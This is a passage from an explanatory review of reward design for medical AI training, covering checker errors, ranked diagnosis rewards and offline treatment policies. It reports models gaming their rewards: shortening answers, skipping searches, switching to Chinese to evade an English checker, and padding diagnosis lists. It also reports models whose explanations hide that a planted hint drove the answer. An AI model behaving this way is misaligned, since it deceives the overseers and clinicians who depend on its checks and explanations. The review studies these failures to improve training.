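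The main results are percentages of right answers. They show that a model can become much better at medical questions without anyone scoring its written reasoning, but they do not establish that the reasoning is sound, because in the genetics task and in *Clinical-R1* accuracy rose while the evidence or the claims got worse. *Beyond Distillation* also reports that trends differed between question sets, and calls for harder tests that focus on reasoning.

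Adding a reward for the written reasoning seldom made answers worse in the studies that tried it. The table compares otherwise similar models. It shows results from the Qwen model for the penalties, from the 4-billion-parameter model with helpers for the genetics task, and on MedQA after learning from examples for CRPO. The imaging figures are macro F1, which weights the three ratings equally, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

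| Reward for the text | Answers without it | Answers with it | How the study judged the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for evasion | 34% | 40% | Mainly with the reward's own detectors |
| Expert similarity × correct answer | 45.6% | 51.6% | Against the same kind of expert text |
| Equal weight on requests and outcome | 73.2% | 73.2% | By the evidence found, not the text |
| Similarity to a reference chain | 65.9% | 68.9% | Not reported |
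| CRPO | 51.1% | 53.1% | By language models that count claims |

The first gain could be due to chance, since the test had only 200 questions. The other gains are also small, so repeated training runs would be useful for checking them. Still, the table gives little reason to expect that a modest reward for the written reasoning will reduce accuracy much.

The more serious risk is that the model learns to sound right. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) tested for this in a model that searches for medical evidence and earns reward when the evidence supports its sentences. The researchers measured how closely the wording of those sentences overlapped with the best supporting passage. The overlap was 0.26 after training on outcomes alone and 0.34 with the evidence reward, where 1 means identical text, so the reward did bring the model's wording closer to its sources. The model was not simply copying, since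 it combined several passages in 78% of the 50 rollouts the researchers read, and it did not become vaguer. Staying close to a source is often desirable when the model reports a finding, but it is less useful when the patient differs from those in the source.

Detailed marking schemes may be harder to satisfy with style alone. In *FaithMed* (2026), clinicians designed criteria for evidence-based reasoning, a program refined them, and the training applied them to individual steps. Crediting individual steps worked better than giving the whole attempt one score, whereas *C-MIG* found the opposite when it rewarded the information gained from looking up documents. *FaithMed* reports improvements in accuracy and reasoning. However, the researchers developed the criteria for evaluation and also used them as the reward, so clinicians still need to confirm the improvement in reasoning using their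 own criteria.

In the infertility study described earlier, clinicians rated the model's reasoning lower after training that rewarded only its decisions, although its accuracy had not fallen. A sensible compromise is to reward features of the text that can be checked against the patient's record, such as whether a cited finding appears there, but not style. Rollout B would then lose reward for its false claim about the electrocardiogram, even if the rest of its text read like an expert's.

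### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' answers depend on the information their explanations use. ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 100 medical exam questions and explained their answers step by step. The researchers then blanked out the parts of the question that the explanation relied on, one at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

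They interpret this as a sign that explanations often do not drive answers, but it could also happen when a model reasons well. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same disease, so the model can lose one and still reach the right diagnosis. The test also changes the question rather than the explanation, so it does not directly measure whether the explanation drives the answer.

Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models after the deletions, so the deletions spoiled more answers than they repaired. Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this is true only of the rates at which wrong answers were repaired and right answers spoiled. ChatGPT-5 had answered just 8 of the 100 questions wrongly, so a high rate of repair among those 8 amounts to few answers.

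Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint. The hint had usually changed the answer, but ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned it in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

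When the hint named the right option, the models chose it almost every time. A checker would then give full marks to both the correct answer and the plausible medical argument. Training environments can contain such hints by accident, as *MedAction*'s simulator does through the tests it makes available. A model could infer the disease from which tests are available and then write an explanation based entirely on symptoms.

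A more direct test is to edit the reasoning itself. In rollout A, an experimenter could change the text to say that the blood pressure is the same in both arms, then let the model continue from there. If the model still diagnoses dissection, that statement did not determine the diagnosis. If it switches to a heart attack, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may defer to whatever text it is given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) proposes a version of this test for models that read medical images. The test makes clinically meaningful changes to the reasoning and controls for where the text appears to come from, to separate real dependence on the reasoning from deference.

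None of the studies of the four main designs reports such a test, so it is unknown whether rewarding the text makes the answer depend on it more. Developers could find out by running the test before and after training. More dependence would not always be an improvement, since DRG-Sapphire, the hospital coding model, became less accurate when its reward made it reason before giving the code.

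## What if the check on the diagnosis is itself wrong?

Errors in checking the diagnosis distort a coupled reward more than an additive one. If diagnosis and management are each worth 0.5, a rollout that gets both right loses 0.5 under the additive reward when the checker wrongly rejects its diagnosis, and the full 1 under the coupled reward. Wrongly accepting a diagnosis adds 0.5 to the additive reward and up to 1 to the coupled reward.

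### What random errors do to the gate

Suppose the checker accepts a correct diagnosis with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. Accepting the diagnosis opens the gate to management credit. A policy that diagnoses a share p of cases correctly opens the gate in a share

sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

When we compare two policies, the f at the front cancels, so the gap between them is multiplied by s − f. Of the two invented policies from earlier, A admits everyone and diagnoses 10% of cases correctly, while B diagnoses 30% correctly. If s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, A opens the gate in 18% of cases and B in 34%, so the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 16.

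The loss is mild if the checker's errors are unrelated to the management. The average coupled reward is then 0.153 for A and 0.289 for B, compared with 0.085 and 0.27 under a perfect checker. A gains more from the errors because it misdiagnoses more often, and half of its management credit now follows a wrong diagnosis. But f would have to exceed 54% before A overtook B.

Checker errors do more harm on hard cases. If the policy names the right disease in 2% of its rollouts, the same checker accepts 11.6% of all rollouts, and only about one in six of the accepted diagnoses is correct. The share of eight-rollout groups that give no training signal on such a case falls from 85% with a perfect checker to 37%, but most of the added signal comes from wrong diagnoses. If only one rollout in a group is accepted, it gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its diagnosis is right or wrong.

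If the checker accepts each wrong disease 10% of the time and the right one 90% of the time, training still improves the policy's diagnoses, though slowly. Errors that favour a particular answer are much more dangerous. Suppose the checker accepts the vague answer "acute cardiovascular event" for 40% of patients with chest pain. A policy that gives this answer to everyone passes the check more often than B does. A checker's average error rate therefore matters less than how often it accepts the best answer a policy could give without examining the patient.

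### Matching one disease name to another

The simplest checker accepts only an exact match to the text of the reference diagnosis. It almost never accepts a wrong disease, but it rejects "myocardial infarction" when the reference is "heart attack". Comparing disease codes, such as the ICD's, removes differences in wording, though two coders may choose different codes for the same illness. A checker can recognize more matches by using an ontology, a database that lists each disease's synonyms and subtypes. A language model can judge any wording, but its verdicts are less predictable.

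Developers often combine these methods. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Alibaba Group that learned diagnosis from 16,000 cases. Its checker relies first on ICD matching rules, which are harder to exploit, and adds a language model to handle synonyms, related codes and incomplete labels. The combination improved diagnosis by 3 percentage points over rules alone. The report doesn't include the two scores behind this difference or any repeated runs, but an improvement makes sense because strict rules keep f low at the expense of s, and a judge that recognizes synonyms can raise s by more than it raises f.

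Li, Yan and colleagues also ran the checker eight times to make its scores more accurate. Repetition reduces random errors. If a checker errs 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But repetition doesn't help if the checker wrongly accepts a certain phrase every time.

The checker in *TrustMed-RL* grades each match before deciding whether to accept the diagnosis. A full match (the same disease, completely specified) counts as 1, and a core match (the right disease with a detail such as the subtype, site or stage missing or wrong) counts as 0.85. A partial match, which identifies only a component such as a complication, counts as 0.50. The program adds up the matches and divides the total by

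0.3 × diseases named + 0.7 × diseases in the reference

Any score below 0.85 then becomes 0, and any other score normally becomes 1. (It becomes 0.5 if the ontologies strongly contradict the match.) For a patient with one reference disease, this gives:

| Answer | Score | Diagnosis credit |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | 1.00 | 1 |
| Core match | 0.85 | 1 |
| Partial match | 0.50 | 0 |
| Full match plus one wrong disease | 0.77 | 0 |

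Despite the grades, the result is nearly all-or-nothing. A partial match on its own gets no credit, and an answer such as "dissection or heart attack" gets none either, even when one of the two is right.

The accuracies given earlier, 37.1% for the trained model and 37.9% for GPT-4o, count core matches as correct. If only full matches count, they fall to 15.3% and 20.8%, and the gap between the models grows from 0.8 to 5.5 points. The reward is the same for a core match as for a full one, so training does little to teach the policy the missing details. These details can affect treatment. A tear in the first part of the aorta usually needs emergency surgery, whereas doctors use drugs to treat many tears further along.

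The researchers tested their judges on 100 pairs of disease names whose relationship they knew from an ontology. On its own, GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used in training, was too strict with subtypes. Adding the ontologies, which can raise the judge's grade, reduced its average error from 0.169 to 0.017. This result is partly circular, because one of the ontologies supplied the test pairs. The remaining errors were all in the ten pairs of different diseases from the same small group. The average credit for these pairs rose from 0 to 0.17, which corresponds to accepting two of them as core matches, while the judge still accepted none of the 20 unrelated pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that f can be low on average and much higher for diseases that are easy to confuse.

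Even people are unsure how to grade the harder pairs. Two physicians and two language models labelled the 200 pairs on which the judges disagreed most. For 61 of them, no grade had the support of at least two raters, including at least one physician. The training judge matched the raters' grade on 46% of the remaining 139. Agreement would be far higher on ordinary pairs, but many diagnoses on hard training cases may be more like these.

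### Does a ranked list soften the gate?

Doctors usually start with a ranked list of possible diseases, called a differential diagnosis, and a reward can give credit for this list. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples, in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Their 7-billion-parameter model reads the patient's history and the microscope findings, lists possible diseases, requests further examinations, and gives its final diagnosis once it has the results.

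If the correct disease is in position i on a list of n, the diagnosis reward is

e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

and it is 0 if the disease is missing. The setting τ controls how steeply the reward falls with position. Hua and colleagues used 0.8 for cases without further test results and 1.5 for cases with them.

| Position of the correct disease | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
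| Only disease named | 1 | 1 |
| First of three | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Second of three | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Third of three | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| First of ten | 0.71 | 0.49 |

With the lower setting, seven extra candidates cost almost nothing as long as the right disease comes first. The higher setting penalizes long lists more. The researchers compared versions of the reward on 386 test cases:

| Reward | Correct disease on the first list | Final diagnosis correct | Diseases on the first list |
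|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a hit, 0 otherwise | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.6 |
| Ranked, τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.7 |
| Ranked, τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.3 |
| Ranked, τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.4 |

Ranking alone hardly changed the final diagnosis. Only the version that changed τ when test results were available did clearly better, by about 6 points. Confirming a difference of that size would require repeated training.

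In a coupled reward, a designer could multiply the management credit by this ranked score instead of by 0 or 1. This would help most on hard cases. If the policy ranks the right disease first in 2% of rollouts but lists it at any rank in 20%, the share of groups of eight rollouts that all get no reward falls from 85% to 17%.

However, the ranked score doesn't reward a model for expressing uncertainty. The scores for the positions on a list add up to 1, so the average reward for a list is a weighted average of the probabilities of the diseases on it. That average can't exceed the probability of the most likely disease, so the best strategy is to name only that disease. The trained models still listed more than seven diseases, so they had not learned this strategy.

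The earlier patient had a 60% chance of a heart attack and a 40% chance of a dissection, and the ordinary coupled reward favoured the clot-dissolving drug over scanning first by 0.60 to 0.57. If the model lists both diseases with the heart attack first, the ranked gate at τ = 1.5 gives 0.51 for scanning and 0.46 for the drug, so scanning becomes the better choice for that list. But the model still earns the most reward by naming only the heart attack and giving the drug.

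The designer could correct this by keeping the ranked score for the diagnosis credit but opening the gate fully whenever the right disease is among the first three on the list. Listing both diseases and scanning would then average 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the drug. But a policy could write "heart attack, pulmonary embolism, dissection" for every patient with chest pain, and the gate would open for patients with any of the three. The check on management would then have to catch the errors that the gate lets through.

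Hua and colleagues found shortcuts of this kind in training. Their model added rare diseases to its list for every case and used descriptions so broad that they fitted many diseases. To counter this, they gave the judge the diseases that the original doctors had considered and rejected. An answer that also matches most of these counts as too vague, so the model loses the credit for its match and a further 0.3. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of rejected diseases. The researchers also check for contradictions with basic facts, such as a diagnosis that is impossible for the patient's sex.

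The choice of judge affects the score even without such tricks. Three language models judged the trained model's final diagnoses on 110 English cases. GPT-5 accepted 28.2% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-Max accepted 41.8% of the same answers. This gap is wider than any between the rewards in the table above.

A human expert also judged 50 cases. The expert's agreement with the language models on the final diagnosis had a Cohen's kappa of 0.646, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the checker and the expert accept the same share of answers, and the expert is always right, kappa equals the noisy gate's s − f. At a kappa of 0.646, the gap between two policies would therefore shrink by about a third. This is a rough guide, because it rests on one expert and few cases, and the judge used in training was a different model.

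### A checker with no signal and a checker that the policy exploited

Agreement with an expert describes a checker on a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy keeps changing its answers. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, studied what happens then. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer patients' questions, such as whether eating flakes of skin from psoriasis could cause prion disease, after searching medical texts. A checker splits each answer into claims and labels each one as supported by the retrieved texts, contradicted by them or neutral. It tests evidence, not diagnoses, but its verdict multiplies the rest of the reward as a gate does:

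base × (1 + support) + format penalty

The program scores each claim and averages the scores to get a support score. A supported claim scores up to +1, a neutral one 0, and a contradicted one as low as −1.5. Full support doubles the base reward, and a strong enough contradiction cancels it.

One checker used Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, and chose the model's most probable label for each claim. It labelled 97–99% of claims neutral, so the support score was about 0 for every rollout and the checker had no effect on training. In the gate's notation, s and f were both close to 0. The model performs well on standard tests with a balanced mix of labels, so the problem did not show up in those tests.

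Much of the error arose because the system cut the retrieved passages to 256 tokens, often only a sentence or two, before the checker read them. Extending the passages to 768 tokens raised the share of claims labelled as supported from 0 to 35.7%. Splitting the answers into simpler claims raised it only to 37.5%, and using GPT-4o-mini to judge the claims raised it to between 65.6% and 77.5%. A small classifier trained on clinical text labelled 54% of claims as supported without any of these changes.

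GPT-4o-mini gave a much stronger signal, and the policy exploited it. Each countermeasure led to another shortcut:

| Change to the training | What the policy then did |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as checker | Shortened its answers from 394 to 130 characters on average |
| Penalty for very short or badly formatted answers | Wrote 216 characters, but did not search at all in 98% of cases |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | Searched in 96.6% of cases, but wrote only 141 characters |
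| Limits on searches and turns, set by difficulty | Answered in Chinese in 64.4% of cases |
| Instruction to answer in English | Stopped answering in Chinese |

A short answer contains few claims that the evidence could contradict. One said only that psoriasis flakes may not lead to prion disease but that the patient should avoid eating them. The checker found its single claim supported, and it may well have been right. The problem was that the reward averaged over whichever claims the policy made. A vague diagnosis can pass the check in the same way, because "heart disease" is true of a patient with a heart attack. Ji and colleagues think switching to Chinese helped because the checker's instructions were in English and it found fewer contradictions in Chinese text.

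Multiplying was supposed to prevent some of this. Ji and colleagues argue that support cannot compensate for a wrong answer, since a wrong answer has a base reward near 0. But a sixth of the base reward is for length, and any answer of at least 80 characters earns all of it. Most of the rest is for matching the reference exactly, which free-text answers will rarely do. A typical answer, whose word overlap with the reference is about 0.2, therefore has a base reward of roughly 0.22. An answer that shares no words with the physician's reference has 0.17, but full support doubles that to 0.33, which is more than the typical answer earns without support. A coupled reward would have the same flaw if credit for format helped an answer pass the gate.

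Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains better than a strong one, but their results support this only weakly. They measured quality by BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with a physician's answer. Answers scored 0.600 with the small classifier, 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.599 with the checker that gave no signal. When they halved or doubled the weight on the checker, GPT-4o-mini did better than the classifier. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the classifier had 85.3% of its claims labelled as supported, a strong signal by their definition, yet it did not fall into the same shortcuts. Each result also comes from one training run, though the collapse to neutral verdicts and the sequence of shortcuts are much larger effects and harder to attribute to chance.

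They recommend monitoring the checker's verdicts on the policy's own answers during training. The reward would have been a poor warning because, with GPT-4o-mini, it had already levelled off around step 50, about ten steps before the answers began to shrink. A developer training a diagnostic model could record how often the checker accepts each disease name and ask clinicians to review the names whose acceptance rate is rising fastest.

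Training a specialized judge does not guarantee a reliable check either. In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues trained three language models to judge whether a chain of linked medical concepts leads to the correct diagnosis for a patient. Some training methods made the models good at this, but the skill transferred poorly to summarizing diagnoses and answering medical questions.

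### When the record is wrong

A perfect match with the reference is no help if the reference is wrong. Suppose a share e of the records names the wrong disease, and a wrong diagnosis by the policy matches that mistaken record with probability q. The gap between two policies then shrinks by

(s − f)(1 − e − eq)

When s = 0.9, f = 0.1, q = 0.5 and 10% of the records are wrong, the factor falls from 0.80 to 0.68. Random errors in the records therefore slow training, much as random errors by the checker do.

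But doctors' mistakes are not random. For example, some patients' findings might imply a 60% chance of a dissection and a 40% chance of a heart attack. If the hospital recorded more than one in six of these patients' dissections as heart attacks, "heart attack" would become the more common label, and a policy trained on the records would earn more reward by repeating the doctors' mistake. An additive reward might not do better, because doctors who misdiagnosed a dissection probably also treated it as a heart attack, so the reference for management would contain the same error.

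GRPO can make a wrong label more influential than its frequency suggests. Suppose the record wrongly lists a heart attack, and seven of eight rollouts correctly name a dissection while the eighth names the heart attack. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If all eight had named the dissection, their advantages would all have been zero and the wrong label would have done no harm.

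Discarding easy cases also raises the proportion of wrong labels. At the start of each pass through the data, Li, Yan and colleagues removed the cases their model had already mastered, which made training about 20% more efficient. But when a model correctly diagnoses a mislabelled patient, its answer is marked wrong, so the case stays in. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the model masters 60% of the correctly labelled cases, removing those cases raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 12%.

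For this reason, when the model repeatedly gives the same answer to a case and is marked wrong, the label is worth checking. Li, Yan and colleagues had a strong model answer the training cases, flagged those where its answer differed from the label, and asked medical experts to correct the labels. They found that more accurate data improved diagnosis after reinforcement learning, but they do not say how many labels the experts changed.

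Even a correct label can mislead if the evidence shown to the model is wrong. When a case report has no examination results, the simulator that Hua and colleagues built generates them from the true diagnosis and a database of typical findings. In their evaluation, 84.8% of the simulator's results were correct. When a result is wrong, a model that reasons properly from it may reach a diagnosis that the checker rejects.

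Flagging disagreements between the model and the record misses the errors they share. If both label a dissection as a heart attack, nobody reviews the case. Reviewers would also need to examine a random sample of the cases where the two agree, preferably using later scans, operations or autopsies that show what the patient had.

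## Can patient outcomes be rewarded instead?

Rewarding patient outcomes would avoid relying on wrong diagnoses in the record, because hospitals rarely make mistakes about whether a patient died. Researchers have trained treatment policies this way, mostly for intensive care. These policies are usually small networks that choose doses. The reward is survival, a measure of the patient's condition, or both, and no checker scores a diagnosis.

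### Learning from past care

GRPO compares several attempts at the same case. A policy that learns from real outcomes cannot make this comparison, because each patient received one course of treatment and nobody knows how the patient would have done on another. Trying out doses on patients to find out would be unethical. The policy therefore learns offline, from a fixed set of records that give the patient's state at each step, the treatment the doctors chose and what happened next.

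A common method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward of each treatment in each state and picks the treatment with the highest estimate. The estimates are unreliable for treatments that doctors rarely chose, and picking the highest estimate favours treatments whose estimates are too high by chance. Offline algorithms counteract this by lowering the estimates for rarely chosen treatments, or by considering only treatments that doctors might have chosen.

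It is just as hard to judge the finished policy, since nobody has used it on a patient. Weighted importance sampling reuses the outcomes of past patients and gives more weight to those whose treatment resembles what the new policy would choose. A patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

probability that the policy chooses the recorded treatment / probability that doctors choose it

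Such products quickly become very large or very small. Suppose the policy is 10% more likely than the doctors to choose each recorded treatment for one patient, and 10% less likely for another. After 72 hourly decisions, the first patient counts about 1.9 million times as much as the second. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, estimates how many equally weighted patients would be as informative as the weighted ones. If one patient has a weight of 10 and ten others each have a weight of 1, the eleven are equivalent to only about 3.6 equally weighted patients.

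Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights. It trains a separate network to predict the reward that would follow if a patient received a given treatment now and the policy made all later decisions. However, its predictions rest on little data for treatments that few similar patients received.

These difficulties have misled researchers before. The AI Clinician, a 2018 system for treating sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), was trained on whether patients died within 90 days, and it seemed to outperform doctors. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that later analysis found this advantage was partly an artefact of the evaluation.

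### Survival, physiology or both?

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, compared rewards on three intensive care tasks. These were choosing fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for 7,501 patients with sepsis, setting the ventilator for 2,168 patients, and setting the intensity of kidney replacement, a form of dialysis, for 857 patients.

The survival-only reward is +100 if the patient leaves intensive care alive, −100 if the patient dies there, and zero before then. The researchers did not count later deaths, arguing that a policy should be judged only on what it can control. The step-wise reward is based on changes in the patient's condition, such as organ failure in sepsis or kidney function during dialysis. The combined reward includes both.

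The table gives each policy's score by weighted importance sampling, with 95% intervals in brackets. Scores closer to zero are better. The last row is for the researchers' own reward, medR, in the version that used GPT-4.

| Training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Kidney replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the doctors' care) | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −56.9 (−57.3 to −56.6) | −87.6 (−92.5 to −82.8) |
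| Survival only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.1 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
| Step-wise | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −25.0 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
| Combined | −17.7 (−18.9 to −16.6) | −24.3 (−25.6 to −23.2) | −35.6 (−51.8 to −19.9) |
| medR | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

The step-wise reward did much better than rewarding survival alone in sepsis and clearly better in ventilation. Combining the two did no better than the step-wise reward alone in either task. In sepsis the combined reward scored lower, but the two rewards were tested in different studies, so the survival term may not be the reason. In kidney replacement, the intervals for the trained policies overlap too much to show that any reward is better.

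Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the survival-only reward to luck. They argue that a robust patient can survive poor treatment and a very ill one can die despite the best care, so a single reward at the end teaches the policy "superstitious" habits. That is plausible, but the scores come from a separate reward, which the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the evaluation, and do not measure survival. The policy trained on survival alone was therefore scored on a reward it was not trained on, and we can't tell from the table which policy would keep more patients alive. The researchers also measured how often each policy agreed with the doctors in patients who survived. In sepsis, the policies chose the same combination of doses as the doctors 25% to 28% of the time, but agreement is a limited measure of quality because a policy that improved on the doctors would have to disagree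 with them in some cases.

The medR reward has the form of potential-based shaping with a charge for treatment:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC

Here Φ is a score for the patient's health, C is the cost of the treatment and λ is the weight on that cost. A language model writes the code for Φ and C. Φ gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks as the stay goes on, which is meant to reward early recovery. Because there is no separate reward for survival, the total over T steps is just γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), minus the treatment costs.

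This form can also reward undertreatment. In Xu and colleagues' sample function for sepsis, the health rating halves every 48 hours. With γ = 0.99, perfect health after 72 hours is then worth at most 0.17 at the start of treatment. An hour on the highest dose of vasopressors lowers the reward by 0.25, if the reward subtracts the penalty in full. A policy could therefore score better by withholding the drug than by using it to save the patient. Xu and colleagues report that medR's policies gave lower doses than the others and regard this as efficiency, but the scores don't show whether patients were treated efficiently or too little.

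### When severity looks like a treatment effect

An outcome reward also lets a model exploit a bias in the patient records. Doctors treat sicker patients more intensively, and those patients die more often, so a helpful treatment can look harmful.

Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 5% to 4% in mildly ill patients and from 50% to 40% in severely ill ones. Among 1,000 patients of each kind, doctors give it to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones:

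| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | 8 | 800 | 40 |
| Severe | 800 | 320 | 200 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 328 | 1,000 | 140 |

A learner that has no data on severity learns to withhold the drug, because 33% of treated patients died and only 14% of untreated patients did. The estimated death rate under this policy is therefore 14%, compared with 23% under the doctors, but if a hospital followed the policy, 27.5% of patients would die. The estimate is too low because the policy chooses the option doctors gave to patients who were likely to recover anyway. The survival estimates for liver cancer described earlier could be too optimistic for a similar reason.

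Comparing patients of equal severity gives the right answer here. Another remedy is to predict each patient's risk from severity and reward only the difference between the prediction and the outcome. The average risk of death is 4.8% for the mild cases and 42% for the severe ones. Compared with these predictions, the treated group had 17.6 fewer deaths and the untreated group had 17.6 more. The drug now looks helpful, but its apparent benefit is 3.5 percentage points when the true average is 5.5. The benefit is underestimated because many of the severe patients used to make the predictions had received the drug, so the predictions already include some of its effect.

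### A gain that shrank after correction

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) looked for this problem in a South Korean stroke registry. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients at 20 hospitals. It tests policies that choose among six drug strategies for preventing further strokes, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The outcome is the patient's score after three months on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee designed 14 rewards. The standard one is the negative of the Rankin score divided by 6, minus a further 0.3 if the patient died and plus 0.1 if the score is 0 or 1. It also has a term for early changes in severity, but about 80% of records lack the necessary measurement.

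Some versions subtract another 0.2 if the patient's condition worsens markedly within 72 hours. To correct for severity, Rhee trained a model to predict the Rankin score from features other than treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The same method adjusts the early-worsening penalty for severity. The table shows how much better the learned policy appears to perform than the doctors, as estimated by fitted Q-evaluation.

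| Final outcome | Penalty for early worsening | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | None | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| As recorded | As recorded | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Corrected | None | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Corrected | As recorded | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Corrected | Corrected | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
| One year, as recorded | None | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
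| One year, corrected | None | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

The gain in the second row is statistically significant (p = 0.0002) but small. One point on the Rankin scale, the smallest change that matters clinically, equals 0.167, so the gain is about 0.06 of a point. After full correction, it shrinks to 0.015 of a point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.291). For the one-year outcomes, available for 35,744 patients, the gain disappeared entirely. In the fourth row, the policy looks worse than the doctors. Because the estimate changes sign with the form of the reward, it is a poor basis for changing anyone's treatment.

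A standard check, the E-value, did not detect the problem. It measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the gain of 0.0101 it was 18.37, which seems to make such an explanation unlikely. Rhee argues that the check overlooks severity that enters through the reward. A simpler problem is that the E-value was designed for risk ratios, and the conversion used here divides the gain by its standard error, so a tiny effect gets a high E-value if the estimate is precise enough.

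The other ways of evaluating the policy were worse. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of 94 patients out of 44,894. Across about 450 training runs, the policy's own training produced values 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

The size of the correction is harder to interpret than it appears from the table. Subtracting a prediction made from admission data lowers the value of the learned policy and of the doctors' care equally, because the prediction is the same whichever treatment follows. With exact estimates, the gap between the two values would not change. It did change, so either the estimates were inaccurate or the prediction used more than admission data.

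Both are possible. The policy's description of a patient had 421 features, while the prediction model used 743, including the cause of the stroke. The extra features may have helped remove differences between patients that the policy's own estimates had missed, which is the purpose of the correction. However, according to an appendix, Rhee removed disability and stroke severity at discharge from the same pool of features when building the policy's description. If the prediction model kept them, the correction also subtracted any benefit the acute treatment had produced by discharge. Rhee estimates that the correction absorbs at most 27% of a real effect, which would raise the 0.0033 in the third row to at most 0.0045, but the estimate assumes that all the features date from admission.

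Evidence from outside reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. In a simpler comparison of patients with and without statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), the same correction removed 75% of the apparent benefit. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. Anticoagulants prevent the resulting strokes, but patients with the condition who took them had a rate of new strokes and other recurrences 1 percentage point higher than those who didn't. Rhee attributes this difference to the treated patients having had worse strokes to begin with.

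Reinforcement learning could still improve stroke care. In this study, more than 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation already received anticoagulants, which left little to improve, and almost none of the patient information given to the policy changed between the two decisions. But the study could have detected a gain of about 0.006 with the corrected outcome, so a large benefit in these hospitals is unlikely.

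### Milestones for chronic disease

Outcomes are available more often in chronic disease than in intensive care, because doctors measure blood pressure or blood sugar repeatedly over the years. Singh and colleagues propose rewarding three milestones, which for high blood pressure are a fall of at least 15 mmHg in the upper reading, a move to a milder stage, and a sustained reading below 130/80. Each milestone is rewarded only once, and each action carries a small penalty. The first and third milestones resemble the targets in ACCESS, a Medicare payment scheme that gives similar weight to improvement and control.

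Rewarding milestones gives a more frequent signal. Singh and colleagues estimate 0.7 to 1.5 rewards per patient per year, compared with 0.2 for control alone and about 0.01 for deaths. In their simulation, however, policies trained on milestones did worse than those trained on a single reward at the end. The table shows the percentage of simulated patients who reached the first milestone and the percentage who reached control. Both trained policies gave more weight to records from clinicians whose patients did well.

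| Policy | Blood pressure: first milestone | Blood pressure: control | Diabetes: first milestone | Diabetes: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinicians | 96% | 14% | 91% | 27% |
| Milestone reward | 89% | 12% | 74% | 17% |
| Single reward at the end | 97% | 18% | 92% | 42% |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the milestones gave too much reward for partial improvement. But in diabetes the policy also reached the first milestone less often, so it cannot simply have stopped at partial improvement. The cause may be the coarse description of the patient, because a reward given only once is hard to predict if the description does not record which milestones the patient has already passed. The researchers expect richer descriptions to help, so the result is stronger evidence against this version of the reward than against milestones in general.

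Milestones also depend on severity, but unlike survival, they favor sicker patients. A patient who starts at 180 mmHg has room for the 15 mmHg fall that earns the first reward, whereas one who starts at 138 can reach control after a fall of 9 and never earn it. No single number defines control for heart failure or chronic kidney disease, so Singh and colleagues would instead reward reaching the recommended treatment, which makes sense only if the diagnosis is right.

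### What would a diagnosis or a severity score fix?

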